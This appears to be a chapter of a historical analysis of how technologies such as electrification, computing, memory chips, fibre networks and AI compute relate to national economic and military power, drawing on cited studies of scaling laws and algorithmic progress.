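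### Why the gains took forty years

David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, attribute most of the delay to buildings and engines that still worked. Factories designed around steam remained profitable, and adding a few motors to them gave few of the benefits of a new layout. Companies got the full benefit when they built new plants, and the favourable investment climate of the 1920s gave many the chance.

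The machines were also unsuited to individual motors at first, because toolmakers had always designed lathes to run from a belt. In 1904 several of the largest lathe manufacturers had adapted only 30 percent of their models, and a 1928 textbook still described motors built into machine tools as a trend.

The electricity supply had to grow as well. In 1909 manufacturers generated the current for 64 percent of their motor capacity themselves, which small firms could rarely afford. In 1919 they bought the current for 57 percent of it from utilities, whose large steam turbines and long transmission lines had cut the price. Customers also needed expertise, because connecting to the grid did not by itself make a factory more productive, so from 1905 Detroit Edison lent manufacturers motors and did the engineering work for free.

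Damron (2025), in *Gains from factory electrification*, checked these explanations against individual factories. Earlier researchers could not do this because the national census records for the period no longer exist. He used state reports on North Carolina factories, including 714 cotton mills between 1905 and 1926, when the share of mills using electricity rose from 5 to 83 percent. Better-run mills may have electrified sooner, so Damron compared each mill with itself over time and found that electrification raised both output and productivity. This method cannot rule out that a mill electrified just when something else about it improved, such as its management. Still, the result agrees with the industry-wide figures. The extra machinery and energy explain little of the gain in output per worker.

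In his data, corporations electrified more readily than partnerships or individual owners, who probably found it harder to raise capital. A hydroelectric plant made adoption more likely, but only within about 30 kilometres. Factories running on steam switched more readily than those running on water, apparently because owners of water power had invested more in their sites. Average wages rose in the mills and factories that electrified, but the best-paid workers gained most and labour's share of output fell.

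How much electricity added to American growth is less certain. Crafts (2001), in *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective*, applied to electricity the growth accounting he had used for steam. Manufacturing productivity, measured against labour and capital together, rose by 5.3 percent a year in the 1920s, after 0.5 percent a year over the previous two decades. Using David and Wright's comparison across industries, he attributed 2.4 points of the 5.3 to unit drive. Manufacturing was roughly 30 percent of the economy, so this comes to about 0.7 points of national growth a year. The electrical industry and the additional electrical equipment contributed another 0.3. The total of about 1 point is well over double the most that steam and railways contributed in Britain, but seven-tenths of it rests on a single statistical comparison.

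Mass immigration from Europe had also ended by the 1920s, and real industrial wages were 50 to 70 percent higher than ten years before, which gave employers good reason to save labour. David and Wright think this change and electrification together caused the productivity surge. They also found that productivity growth accelerated in 13 of 14 groups of manufacturing industries, and this breadth clearly supports Ding's argument.

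Manufacturers outside the United States could buy the equipment and read about the methods. When a mill in Columbia, South Carolina, asked for bids in 1893, the German firm Siemens & Halske competed with Westinghouse and General Electric. Henry Ford was deliberately open about how his assembly lines worked. Owning the technology therefore gave the United States little power to stop others from using it. Its advantage came from how many new factories its companies built around the technology, and by then it was already the largest economy in the world.

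### The world wars

Growth over decades fits Ding's theory, but wars are the best evidence for the view that national power rests on physical resources. A country at war can't wait for a technology to spread, and its enemies will try to stop it from buying what it lacks. The table gives the ratio of the Allies' resources to their opponents', so a figure below 1 means the Allies had less. The figures for the First World War come from Broadberry and Harrison (2005), in *The Economics of World War I*, and those for the Second from Harrison (1998), in *The Economics of World War II*. All the GDP ratios, including those for 1942, are based on prewar output.

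| Comparison | Population | Territory | GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1914, whole alliances with colonies | 5 | 11 | 3 |
| 1914, great powers only | 2 | over 11 | 2 |
| 1938, Britain, France and their empires against Germany, Italy and Japan | 2.7 | 7.5 | 1.4 |
| 1938, the same great powers without their empires | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 1942, all territory that each side controlled | 1.9 | 7 | 1.3 |

Including colonies greatly raises the great powers' totals for population and output, but colonies contributed much less to the fighting. They are a strong example of Beckley's objection to gross totals. In the First World War, Britain's colonies, excluding self-governing Dominions such as Canada, had 380 million people and produced about as much as Britain's 46 million. Most of that output went to feeding the people who produced it, and it was thousands of miles from the front. Broadberry and Harrison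 conclude that poor territories were of little value to a great power at war, and that Britain's trade with rich North America mattered far more.

Germany planned to defeat France within six weeks in 1914, before the size of the two economies could affect the outcome. When that failed, the armies in the west wore each other down for four years. British and American output grew by more than 10 percent during the war, while German and Austrian output was 20 to 25 percent below its prewar level for much of it. Russia, the poorest Allied great power, left the war in 1917, and the United States, the richest, joined. The Central Powers made more artillery pieces than the Allies, about 82,000 to 60,000, but the Allies made more than twice as many aircraft and machine guns and nearly all the tanks.

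Harrison divides the Second World War into two periods. Until late 1941 or early 1942, surprise, speed and skilled generalship gave Germany and Japan one victory after another over a richer coalition. After that the war became one of attrition, and the larger economies could replace their losses and recover from their mistakes. If the United States and the Soviet Union are counted as Allies from the start, the Allied great powers had 2.4 times the GDP of the Axis powers in 1938, 2 times in 1941 and 3.3 times in 1944. These ratios are rough. Harrison warns in *Economics of WW2*, the web page with the book's data, that a spreadsheet error affects the Soviet figures in the published table of yearly GDP.

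Most of the change came from the United States, whose real GDP grew by 72 percent between 1940 and 1945, according to CEPR's essay collection *The Economics of the Second World War*. The Allied lead in weapons production was larger than the lead in GDP. From 1942 to 1944 the Allies produced 2.5 times as many rifles and combat aircraft as the Axis, 3 times as many guns, and 5 times as many tanks and warships.

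American mills made about 80 million tonnes of steel in 1944, more than Germany and Japan together made in two years. On the eastern front, however, the side with less steel won. In 1942 the Soviet Union made about 8 million tonnes, less than half of Germany's output, and its GDP had fallen well below Germany's after the invasion. Harrison nonetheless finds that the Allies' lead over the Axis in weapons production was almost as clear in the east as elsewhere. The Soviet government concentrated its resources on munitions to a degree he would expect only of a much richer country, and Allied supplies helped. He calls the Soviet case the exception to his rule that poor economies disintegrate under massive attack, as Russia's had in the previous war and China's did after 1937.

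Oil production was more concentrated. The United States pumped just over 60 percent of the world's crude oil in 1938 and close to two-thirds in 1945, according to US Bureau of Mines statistics. Japan bought about four-fifths of its oil from the United States until the American government cut off supplies in the summer of 1941. The embargo is the clearest case in these decades of a country using its control of a physical input to deny it to a rival. Instead of giving way, Japan's leaders went to war within months, partly to seize the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies. American submarines stopped most of that oil from reaching Japan, but only later in the war.

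Germany had little oil but plenty of coal, and its chemists knew how to make fuel from coal. Synthetic fuel was expensive, but it kept the air force flying until Allied bombers attacked the plants in May 1944. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey, the official American inquiry into the air war, found that the plants' output of aviation fuel fell from 175,000 tons in April to 5,000 in September. The method had made up for the shortage of oil for years, but it required large factories, which the enemy could find and destroy.

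Harrison concludes that "ultimately, economics determined the outcome." The historian Richard Overy objected that this left no role for moral, political, technical and organisational factors. Broadberry and Harrison reply that such factors mattered but depended on resources. The Allies had poor organisation and low morale at several points in both wars, but each time they had the means to recover. The German army broke through in the spring of 1918 but could not replace its losses.

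The reply is convincing about long wars between coalitions of industrial powers, which are a small share of all wars. It is less convincing about how the coalitions formed. American output counted in 1917 and after 1941 because Germany sank American ships and Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, after which Hitler declared war on the United States. Had the United States stayed out, most of the world's oil and its largest steel industry would not have been committed to the Allied war effort, whatever American companies had been willing to sell.

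## Computers, chips and telecom networks, 1945–2011

For some years after 1945, the United States dominated electronic computing much as it had dominated oil during the war. American universities and companies built most of the computers, and the American government decided which countries could buy them. Weather forecasting was among the first civilian uses. Because forecasts can be checked against the weather, they are a good test of whether a lead in computing produced better results.

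### Weather forecasting

A computer forecasts the weather by starting from measurements of the atmosphere and applying the equations of physics in short time steps to work out how the air will move. The British scientist Lewis Fry Richardson published the method in 1922, but he did the sums by hand and his trial forecast was badly wrong. In 1950 Jule Charney, Ragnar Fjørtoft and John von Neumann tried again on ENIAC, a computer the US Army had paid for during the war. They worked for 33 days and nights, and a 24-hour forecast took about 24 hours to calculate. The forecasts were still accurate enough to start what Yang (2025), in *The First Compute Arms Race*, describes as a global race between weather services for the largest machines. The table gives Yang's dates.

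| Country | First computer used for daily forecasts | Computer available | Routine computer forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | BESK (Swedish-built) | 1954 | 1954 |
| United States | IBM 701 | 1955 | 1955 |
| Japan | IBM 704 | 1959 | 1959 |
| Canada | Bendix G-20 (American) | 1963 | 1963 |
| United Kingdom | Ferranti Mercury, nicknamed Meteor, then a KDF9 | 1959 | 1965 |

The Americans gained a scientific lead from their computers by putting them to daily use early. The Weather Bureau, the Air Force and the Navy set up a joint forecasting unit on 1 July 1954, according to *The History of Numerical Weather Prediction* by NOAA, the American weather and ocean agency. By mid-1955 the unit was issuing two computer forecasts a day, but they were worse than those made by hand. The first measurable improvement came in 1958, and by about 1960 the computer was beating human forecasters. The unit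 had spent those years on dull problems, such as how to feed in the data automatically. The United States also drew on foreign talent, including almost a dozen students of the Japanese meteorologist Shigekata Syono who emigrated to American universities.

Yang points out that the two columns of dates match closely. The match is weaker evidence for the importance of hardware than it seems, because a service needs a computer to run daily computer forecasts, and services whose leaders doubted the method were slow to ask for one. The head of research in Canada had to fight for a machine against superiors who "really did not believe" in computer forecasting. The British Meteorological Office got its own computer in 1959 but took another six years to begin routine computer forecasts. It had chosen a more complicated model of the atmosphere than the Americans, partly because the simple one suited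 the American east coast better than the Atlantic, and for years it had only borrowed machines to run it on. In 1965 a new director, John Mason, scheduled a press conference for a month after his arrival and told his staff to be ready for it. They had wanted six to twelve more months, but they met the deadline.

Sweden briefly led the computer race because the United States would not sell it a computer. When the State Department signalled in 1948 that it would restrict exports, the Swedish government built its own machine, BESK, following von Neumann's published design. In September 1954 the Swedish Air Force used BESK to forecast the winds over a military exercise of 45,000 troops. American competition later hurt Swedish computer makers far more than the export controls had. After Washington relaxed the controls in the 1960s, competition from IBM played a large part in destroying the Swedish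 industry.

Japan kept its own computer industry, but its weather forecasters had slower machines as a result. In the late 1950s the American and Japanese weather services each had an IBM 704, which did about 12,000 calculations a second. The Japanese government wanted a domestic rival to IBM, so its weather service then bought from Hitachi. By Yang's figures, its new 1967 machine did about 307,000 calculations a second, while the one the Americans installed in 1968 did 3 million.

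The American lead in weather forecasting did not last. Cliff Mass, a meteorologist at the University of Washington, told Congress in *A Task of EPIC Proportions* (2019) that NOAA's global model was third or fourth in the world, behind those of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts and the British service, and often the Canadian one. *America's upgraded weather forecast model still lags behind Europe* (Axios, 2019) reported that a new version would do little to close the gap. American law now requires a plan "to restore and maintain United States leadership" in the field, a phrase NOAA quotes in its planning documents.

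Yang attributes the lag to smaller computers, with 8 petaflops at NOAA against 30 at the European Centre (a petaflop is 10¹⁵ calculations a second). The American figure is out of date. NOAA announced in 2023 that its main forecasting computer and its backup each ran at about 14.5 petaflops. Mass has long put more weight on organisation. In *The Uncoordinated Giant* (2006) he complained of duplicated work and poor coordination, and Mass (2024) still counted five agencies running substantial separate forecasting efforts, each short of resources. The joint unit of 1954 had solved this problem for a while, but according to NOAA's *Our History*, three separate centres grew out of it, for the civilian service, the Air Force and the Navy.

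European governments, by contrast, pooled their money in the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which opened in 1975. Three of its senior founders had begun their careers on the Swedish project. Europe overtook the United States in forecasting using a method that Americans had published and an American machine, the Cray-1, which was the Centre's first supercomputer. Chen (2025) found that American models had closed much of the gap for hurricanes over ten years.

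### Soviet steel

The Soviet Union made 12.3 million tonnes of steel in 1945, according to the official figures in Marxists Internet Archive's *Soviet Industrial Output* (2000), less than a sixth of what American mills had made the year before. In 1970 it made 115.9 million tonnes, almost as much as the United States, and in 1975 it made 141.3 million to the United States' 105.8 million. The CINC index, which counts steel, energy, population and soldiers, ranked the Soviet Union above the United States from the early 1970s through most of the 1980s, but the country broke up in 1991.

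The two governments' statistical offices had just published a joint handbook, the U.S. Census Bureau's *USA/USSR* (1991), which is the source of the figures for 1970 and 1975. It left out gross national product because dollars and roubles were too hard to compare, and mostly gave counts instead. The table shows some of its figures for 1988. Some of the American figures are for sales or shipments and may include imports.

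| 1988 | Soviet Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Steel, million tonnes | 163.0 | 90.6 |
| Steel from open-hearth furnaces, million tonnes | 85.6 | 4.6 |
| Fertilizer, million tonnes of nutrient | 37.1 | 23.9 |
| Farm tractors | 559,000 | 52,000 |
| Numerically controlled metal-cutting machine tools | 22,300 | 5,700 |
| Passenger cars | 1.3 million | 7.1 million |
| Personal computers | 123,000 | 10 million |

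The steel total doesn't show how Soviet mills made the steel or what it was used for. More than half came from open-hearth furnaces, a slow, fuel-intensive nineteenth-century process that American mills had nearly abandoned. Going by Maddison's estimates, the Soviet Union made about five times as much steel per unit of GDP as the United States. Some of that went into weapons, and much of the rest went into heavy, wasteful designs, because planners set many targets by weight. Similarly, Soviet factories made more than ten times as many tractors as American farmers bought, but the country still imported tens of millions of tonnes of grain in most years of the 1980s.

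Counting advanced goods instead of steel would probably have misled analysts too. Numerically controlled machine tools, which follow programmed instructions, were among the most advanced factory equipment of the time, and the Soviet Union made about four times as many as American companies shipped. But unit counts leave out how good the machines were, how often they broke down and whether the factories that received them could use them. The United States could also buy the best Japanese tools, which Western export controls kept from Soviet buyers.

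About 45 million personal computers were in use in the United States in 1988, while Soviet factories had made a total of about 210,000 since 1985. Soviet planners had decided in the late 1960s to copy IBM's System/360 mainframes instead of developing their own designs, and the first copies appeared in 1972, when IBM was already selling the next generation. They could not copy the thousands of firms that wrote software for the machines and found uses for them.

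Beckley's measure, which multiplies GDP by GDP per head, puts the Soviet Union much further behind the United States than CINC does. On Maddison's figures, the Soviet score was about 16 percent of the American one in 1973 and 11 percent in 1989. The foreign-policy magazine The American Interest accused scholars of having "consistently exaggerated Soviet power" for more than forty years. This is a fair criticism of the indices, but less fair to the people who feared the Soviet army. The Soviet Union did match the United States in nuclear weapons, by spending perhaps 15 percent of its output on defence, against about 6 percent in the United States. Gross totals such as CINC overstated how long the country could afford the contest, but no measure of resources could have predicted the collapse itself, which also depended on Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms and the republics' wish to leave.

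### Japanese memory chips

Japan led in memory chips, which looked like an industry of the future. Dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), the working memory of a computer, is much the same whoever makes it, so buyers choose by price and reliability. Japanese companies made DRAM cheaper and more reliable, with help from a joint research programme that the government partly funded between 1976 and 1980. Bank loans also let them keep building factories during slumps. By the late 1980s they sold about three-quarters of the world's DRAM and half of all chips. Intel, the American company that had sold the first successful DRAM, left the DRAM business in 1985.

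Some Japanese expected this to bring political power. In *The Japan That Can Say No* (1989), the politician Shintaro Ishihara argued that American missiles depended on Japanese chips, and that Japan could upset the military balance by selling them to the Soviet Union instead. The Japanese government never tried this. Japan relied on the United States for its defence and as its largest export market, and in 1986 it had already agreed under American pressure to stop selling chips cheaply abroad and to help foreign chipmakers sell more in Japan. The higher prices helped South Korean companies enter the market. Japan's near-monopoly lasted less than ten years, and by the early 1990s Samsung was the largest DRAM maker in the world.

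Japan's economy did not overtake the American one. On Maddison's figures, Japanese GDP per head rose to about 85 percent of the American level in 1991, then fell below 75 percent by 2000. This is the third case in Ding's book, and a review of the book, Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony?* (2024), calls it especially effective because it is the one in which the expected change of leader did not happen. As the reviewer presents it, the leading-sector theory predicted that Japan would rise through its strength in chips, computer hardware and consumer electronics. Ding's explanation is that the United States spread computers more widely through its economy because it had trained a much broader base of software engineers and computer scientists.

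Economists usually explain Japan's slowdown mainly by falling asset prices and bad bank loans, rather than by computers. Japanese share and land prices had soared in the late 1980s. Between the end of 1989 and the summer of 1992 the Nikkei share index lost more than 60 percent, and land prices went on falling for over a decade. Banks kept lending to companies that could not repay, partly to avoid admitting their losses, and several large financial firms failed in 1997. Growth dropped from about 4 percent a year in the 1980s to little more than 1 percent in the 1990s.

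The crash explains the timing much better than Ding's account does, because a gap in the use of computers should grow too slowly to stop an economy within two years. But the crash does not explain why American productivity growth sped up after 1995. Economists also disagree about whether the banks were to blame for the whole decade. Fumio Hayashi and Edward Prescott argued in 2002 that slower productivity growth and a shorter working week could account for the slump without any shortage of credit.

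A 2005 study by Dale Jorgenson and Kazuyuki Motohashi bears more directly on Ding's claim. They found that Japanese investment in computers, telecoms and software rose sharply after 1995, and that the industries making this equipment became more productive, but that productivity in the rest of the economy lagged far behind the United States. Japan gained less from its new equipment, much as American factories at first gained little from electric motors. That fits Ding's account of the later 1990s. A supporter of the leading-sector theory could still answer that memory chips, at well under 1 percent of Japanese GDP, were too small an industry to lift the whole economy, and that American companies had meanwhile taken over the more profitable parts of computing.

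### Who profited from the personal computer

Intel moved from memory to processors, the chips that carry out a computer's instructions. IBM had launched its personal computer in 1981 with an Intel processor and an operating system from Microsoft, then a small software company. IBM let Microsoft license the system to others. Within two years Compaq was selling a machine that ran the same programs, and soon dozens of companies were. Customers could easily switch computer makers, but not processors or operating systems, because their software would stop working.

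In 2000 Microsoft kept about 41 cents of every dollar of its sales as profit and Intel about 31. Dell, one of the most successful makers of personal computers, kept about 7. IBM sold its personal-computer business to the Chinese company Lenovo in 2005. Intel earned its high margin making hardware, in some of the most expensive factories in the world. Japanese memory makers owned factories too, but buyers could replace their chips with Samsung's, whereas most personal computers could not run without Intel's design or a compatible one.

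### The fibre-optic boom

Telecom companies learned that a physical network can earn very little when several firms build the same one. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 opened American telephone markets to competition, and demand for the internet seemed unlimited. Executives at WorldCom, one of the largest carriers, spread the claim that traffic was doubling every 100 days, or growing more than twelvefold a year. Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko, researchers at AT&T, checked the evidence in 1998 and found that traffic was roughly doubling each year.

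Telecom companies laid about 80 million miles of fibre in the United States between 1996 and 2001, by a commonly quoted estimate, though estimates vary, partly because one cable can hold hundreds of fibres. Their investment in those years, including switches and wireless networks, came to more than $500 billion, much of it borrowed. Because digging the trench was the expensive part, it made sense for each company to lay many more fibres than it needed, and they all did so at once, often along the same routes. Meanwhile, engineers learned to send dozens of colours of light down a single fibre, each carrying its own signal. This multiplied the capacity of cables already in the ground, making fibre less scarce just when its owners needed it to be scarce. Estimates from 2001 and 2002 put the share of fibre in use at around 5 percent or less.

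Prices collapsed, and many of the companies that had built the networks went bankrupt. Global Crossing, which had laid cables under the Atlantic and the Pacific and linked 27 countries, filed for bankruptcy in January 2002 with $12.4 billion of debt. WorldCom followed in July, after admitting to a huge accounting fraud, in what was then the largest bankruptcy in American history. Williams Communications, Metromedia Fiber Network, 360networks and the Dutch-based KPNQwest also failed within about a year of one another. A company owned by the Singapore government bought 61.5 percent of Global Crossing for $250 million. The industrial group Tyco sold its undersea network, on which it had spent more than $2 billion, to India's VSNL for $130 million.

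The gains went to people who used the capacity. The internet traffic specialist William Norton estimates that an American company paid about $675 a month in 2000 for each megabit per second of connection to the wider internet, and about $5 in 2010. Better equipment accounts for part of this fall. Google began buying unused fibre around 2005, the year YouTube started, and Netflix began streaming films in 2007, which would have been prohibitively expensive at the old prices. Indian companies that did software and office work for foreign clients increased their exports from about $6 billion to $50 billion in the same decade, though cheap skilled labour also contributed. Much of the benefit of Britain's railways had similarly gone to passengers and shippers rather than investors. The railways and the fibre lasted long enough for others to use them, but it is less certain that the chips in a data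 centre will.

The American government gained power from the network without needing to own any of it. Much of the world's traffic crossed the United States, where the law let intelligence agencies collect it from the companies that carried it, as documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed in 2013. Before the government approved the sale of Global Crossing in 2003, it made the Singaporean buyer agree to run the American part of the company's network from a centre in the United States staffed by American citizens.

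## From better algorithms to more chips, 2012–2024

AI research in the 2010s gave no government the kind of control that the United States had over internet traffic. Researchers bought processors from ordinary computer shops and published their methods online, and countries that wanted to lead in AI worried mainly about talent and data. By January 2025, American officials had written a rule to ration AI chips to most countries.

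### Leadership by algorithm

A neural network learns from examples instead of following a programmer's rules. Researchers had worked on the idea since the 1950s, but *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Hwang, 2018) describes it as a niche subject until shortly before the paper was written. It became a central one through ImageNet, an annual contest in which programs had to name the objects in photographs. In 2010 and 2011 no team got its error rate below 25 percent. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a neural network, now known as AlexNet, with an error rate of about 15 percent, compared with 26 percent for the runner-up.

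Three researchers trained AlexNet for five or six days on two GTX 580 graphics cards, which Nvidia sold to video-game players for about $500 each. The cards' many small cores worked in parallel, which suited neural networks. Hwang argues, surely correctly, that data would not have revived neural networks without this computing power. But almost any university could afford two such cards, so the advantage lay in knowing how to use them. In 2013 Google paid a reported $44 million for a company that consisted of the three researchers and had no product.

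The transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, also took little computing power to train. It compares all the words in a passage with one another at once, whereas earlier networks read them one by one. In *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), a team mostly at Google reported training its standard version in 12 hours, and a larger one in three and a half days, on a single machine with eight Nvidia GPUs. OpenAI, then a small non-profit laboratory, used the published design for its first GPT model a year later. By 2023 all eight of the transformer's inventors had left Google, most of them to start companies.

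AI researchers normally published their work. *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (2019) examined four of the best-known language models, whose code anyone could download. One of them, ELMo, had been trained in two weeks on only three gaming graphics cards. Many researchers objected when OpenAI, saying it feared misuse, held back the largest version of GPT-2 for nine months in 2019. An article in Defense One (2020) still described research as open and often collaborative, even though Chinese, Russian and American leaders were all calling AI a strategic technology.

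In these years, leading in algorithms meant employing the people who would think of the next good method. Rivals could soon copy each method, so a country could hope to stay ahead only by continuing to produce or attract such people.

In July 2017 China's State Council issued its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which aimed for major breakthroughs by 2025 and for China to be the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core industry worth more than a trillion yuan. The plan listed high-end chips as one of many areas where China lagged, along with basic theory and core algorithms.

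In *AI Superpowers* (2018), Kai-Fu Lee, a venture investor who had run Google's business in China, gave the best-known account of what would decide the contest. He thought the age of discovery was over. Deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, had been the great breakthrough, and the remaining work was to apply it to one business after another. That required data, computing power and engineers who were competent but not necessarily brilliant. Lee argued that once a company had enough computing power and talent, the quality of its products would depend on how much data it had. He compared data to the oil that fuels the generators of an electric age, and said that China produced the most data.

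Lee's emphasis on ordinary engineers and adoption is close to Ding's diffusion theory. But Lee wrongly assumed that a company could have enough compute. The language models that followed kept improving as developers added chips, with no sign of a threshold. They also learned mostly from text on the public web, which American companies could collect as easily as Chinese ones, so China's data about shoppers and payments mattered less than he expected.

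### Early dissent

A few people had already said that compute mattered more than this. The most influential statement was OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), a blog post that counted the calculations behind well-known results. Its unit was the petaflop/s-day, the work of a machine that does 10¹⁵ calculations a second for one day. A single H100 running at full speed does about that much. For AlexNet the sum was:

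2 cards × 0.00158 petaflops per card × 5.5 days × 33 percent utilisation ≈ 0.006 petaflop/s-days

The post's main chart, OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, ended in 2017 with AlphaGo Zero, a program from Google's DeepMind laboratory that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Its training used roughly 1,700 petaflop/s-days of compute, 300,000 times as much as AlexNet's. From 2012, compute in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months. If it had doubled every two years, the pace of Moore's law, it would have grown only sevenfold. AI compute had grown at roughly that slower pace for the half century before 2012.

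Faster chips accounted for part of the rise, but most of it came from researchers who found ways to use more chips at once and employers who were willing to pay for them. OpenAI estimated that even the largest runs used equipment costing a few million dollars, while the world spent a trillion dollars a year on hardware, and concluded that the trend could continue for several years. It also acknowledged exceptions. Training the transformer took 0.089 petaflop/s-days, about one twenty-thousandth as much as AlphaGo Zero in the same year, yet the transformer proved far more important.

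Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, replied within two months that growth at this pace would soon become unaffordable. Researchers at CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, later called the trend unsustainable because of cost, chip supply and engineering difficulties. They were right that the pace would not last. By later estimates, no training run used more compute than AlphaGo Zero's until 2021, so a chart that ended with AlphaGo Zero made growth look steeper than it was. Over the longer run, compute doubled closer to every six months. That is still four times as fast as Moore's law, and developers kept it up by spending more.

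Hwang complained in the same year that policy reports mentioned compute only to say that it had increased. The White House's main report on AI in 2016, for instance, listed powerful computers in passing as one of three causes of recent progress. Hwang thought officials should ask who designed the chips, who made them and where they ran. He expected companies to keep training large models in a few central data centres, while inference would spread to phones and other devices. Governments already treated chip supply chains as a security matter, so he expected the chip trade to become a way to influence AI. He also noticed that researchers could sometimes substitute compute for data, as when AlphaGo Zero learned from games it generated itself, which undermined the comparison of data with oil.

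In *The Bitter Lesson*, Rich Sutton (2019), a Canadian pioneer of machine learning, turned the point into a general rule about research. He wrote that researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision had built human knowledge into their programs, which helped for a while, until more general methods using far more computation overtook them. He concluded that "the only thing that matters in the long run is the leveraging of computation."

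Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" gives advice about methods, though people often cite it as a case for buying chips. He assumed that computation would keep getting cheaper for everyone, so the winner would be whoever had a method that could use it. His argument does not imply that a country gains by owning more computation than others. His examples also don't fully fit his rule, since he acknowledges that modern vision systems still build in some human ideas, such as the assumption that an object looks much the same wherever it appears in a picture.

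### What ten times the compute buys

In January 2020 a team at OpenAI gave the intuition a formula. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers of many sizes on web text and measured their loss. A language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word), and the loss is lower the more probability it gives to the token that actually follows. When developers chose the size of the model well and had enough text, the loss L depended on compute C in a simple way:

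L = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.05

C is the compute in petaflop/s-days. The formula gives a loss of 2.66 with 1 petaflop/s-day and 2.37 with 10. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, which is a reduction of 11 percent. The probability that the model typically gives to the right token rises from 7.0 to 9.4 percent. Halving the loss would take about a million (2²⁰) times the compute.

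Those are poor returns by most standards, but companies found them attractive because they were predictable. The relation held over eight orders of magnitude of compute, and details such as the number of layers made little difference. A company could estimate from small, cheap runs how good a large model would be before paying for it. Kaplan and colleagues warned that the curve must flatten before the loss reaches zero, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) includes this limit by writing the law as a floor plus a term that shrinks with compute, and it presents the law as a description of the range people have tested.

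Few people would have cared about lower loss if it had not come with new abilities. In May 2020 OpenAI published GPT-3, a transformer with 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. Users could ask it to continue a news story or a poem without training it for either. In OpenAI's tests, readers tried to tell whether a person or the model had written a short news article, and they were right 52 percent of the time, hardly better than guessing.

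Kaplan and colleagues had also advised developers how to divide additional compute between a bigger model and more training text. The compute for a training run is roughly 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For ten times the compute, they recommended a model 5.5 times as large and 1.8 times as much text. Most laboratories followed this advice and trained ever larger models on about 300 billion tokens.

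The advice was wrong. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models at DeepMind and fitted a formula with separate terms for the two uses of compute:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the part of the loss that no model can remove. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as it trains on more text. The best use of a compute budget balances the two, and the team found by three different methods that model size and the amount of text should grow at about the same rate. Ten times the compute should therefore go into a model about 3.2 times as large, trained on about 3.2 times as much text. The team traced part of the earlier error to the training schedule Kaplan's team had used. Training takes large steps at first and smaller ones towards the end. Kaplan's team had used one long schedule for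 every model and taken the results for shorter runs from partway through it, before the steps had become small, which made shorter runs look worse than they were. Most of its models had also been much smaller than DeepMind's.

DeepMind tested the new rule on its own largest model, Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. It used the same compute to train Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla beat Gopher and GPT-3 on a wide range of tests, and it was cheaper to run because it was a quarter of Gopher's size. Developers soon trained small models on even more tokens per parameter, because a smaller model costs less each time someone uses it. Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, while the smallest of Meta's Llama 3 models, released in 2024, was trained on nearly 1,900.

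This episode partly supports both sides of the argument. The scaling laws gave companies their reason to buy chips, but the laws were findings about method, and an error in them led companies to waste a good deal of compute for two years. DeepMind published the correction, so all its competitors could use it immediately.

### How much came from methods

Gains such as Chinchilla's are what effective compute is meant to capture. If better methods halve the compute needed for a given result every T months, a developer's position after m months is:

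effective compute = physical compute × 2^(m / T)

Suppose T, the time better algorithms take to double effective compute, is eight months. After two years, a developer that keeps the same chips has 8 times (2³) the effective compute it started with. A rival that uses the same methods and doubles its chips every six months has 16 times the chips and 128 times the effective compute.

The eight months come from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 study by the research group Epoch AI. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues gathered the results of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 on three standard collections of text and fitted a version of the Chinchilla formula in which methods improve steadily with time. Their best estimate was that the compute needed to reach the same loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent range from 4.5 to 14.3. From 2014 to 2023, a trend of about this pace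 has the same effect as using 22,000 times as much compute. Physical compute grew about a millionfold in the same period, so chips contributed roughly 20 doublings and methods roughly 14.

The range of estimates matters more than the best estimate, because over nine years a halving time of 14.3 months gives a gain of less than 200 times, while one of 4.5 months gives nearly 17 million. Ho and colleagues did not observe a gain as large as 22,000 times in their data. They also caution that laboratories tended to add chips and improve methods at the same time, which makes the two effects hard to separate. Their second analysis, which credits each factor with its average contribution, attributed 60 to 95 percent of the improvement to larger models and more data and 5 to 40 percent to better methods. Their figures exclude work done after the main training, such as teaching a model to reason step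 by step, so they miss some of the progress in methods.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) later tested the methods directly by training models with old and new designs, and found that a method's value depends heavily on how much compute a developer has. With a budget of 10¹⁶ operations, all the progress in methods was worth about 20 times the compute, less than a decade of Moore's law. At the scale of 2023, switching from the previous leading design to the transformer was alone worth 352 times the compute. Ho and colleagues had estimated about 7 times, with a range from 3 to 46. In the 2025 results, the transformer accounts for 72 percent of all the gains, measured in doublings, and Chinchilla's rebalancing for most of the rest. That implies a total gain of about 3,400 times, well below 22,000.

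Both studies extrapolate, the later one from fairly small experiments to budgets it did not test. The dependence on scale is still plausible, because the transformer's great strength is that it keeps improving with more chips. This dependence means the two factors in the formula are not independent, so a published method is most useful to whoever has the most compute. Anyone could use the transformer once it was published, but a university with eight GPUs gained much less from it than Google did.

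### Compute enters American policy

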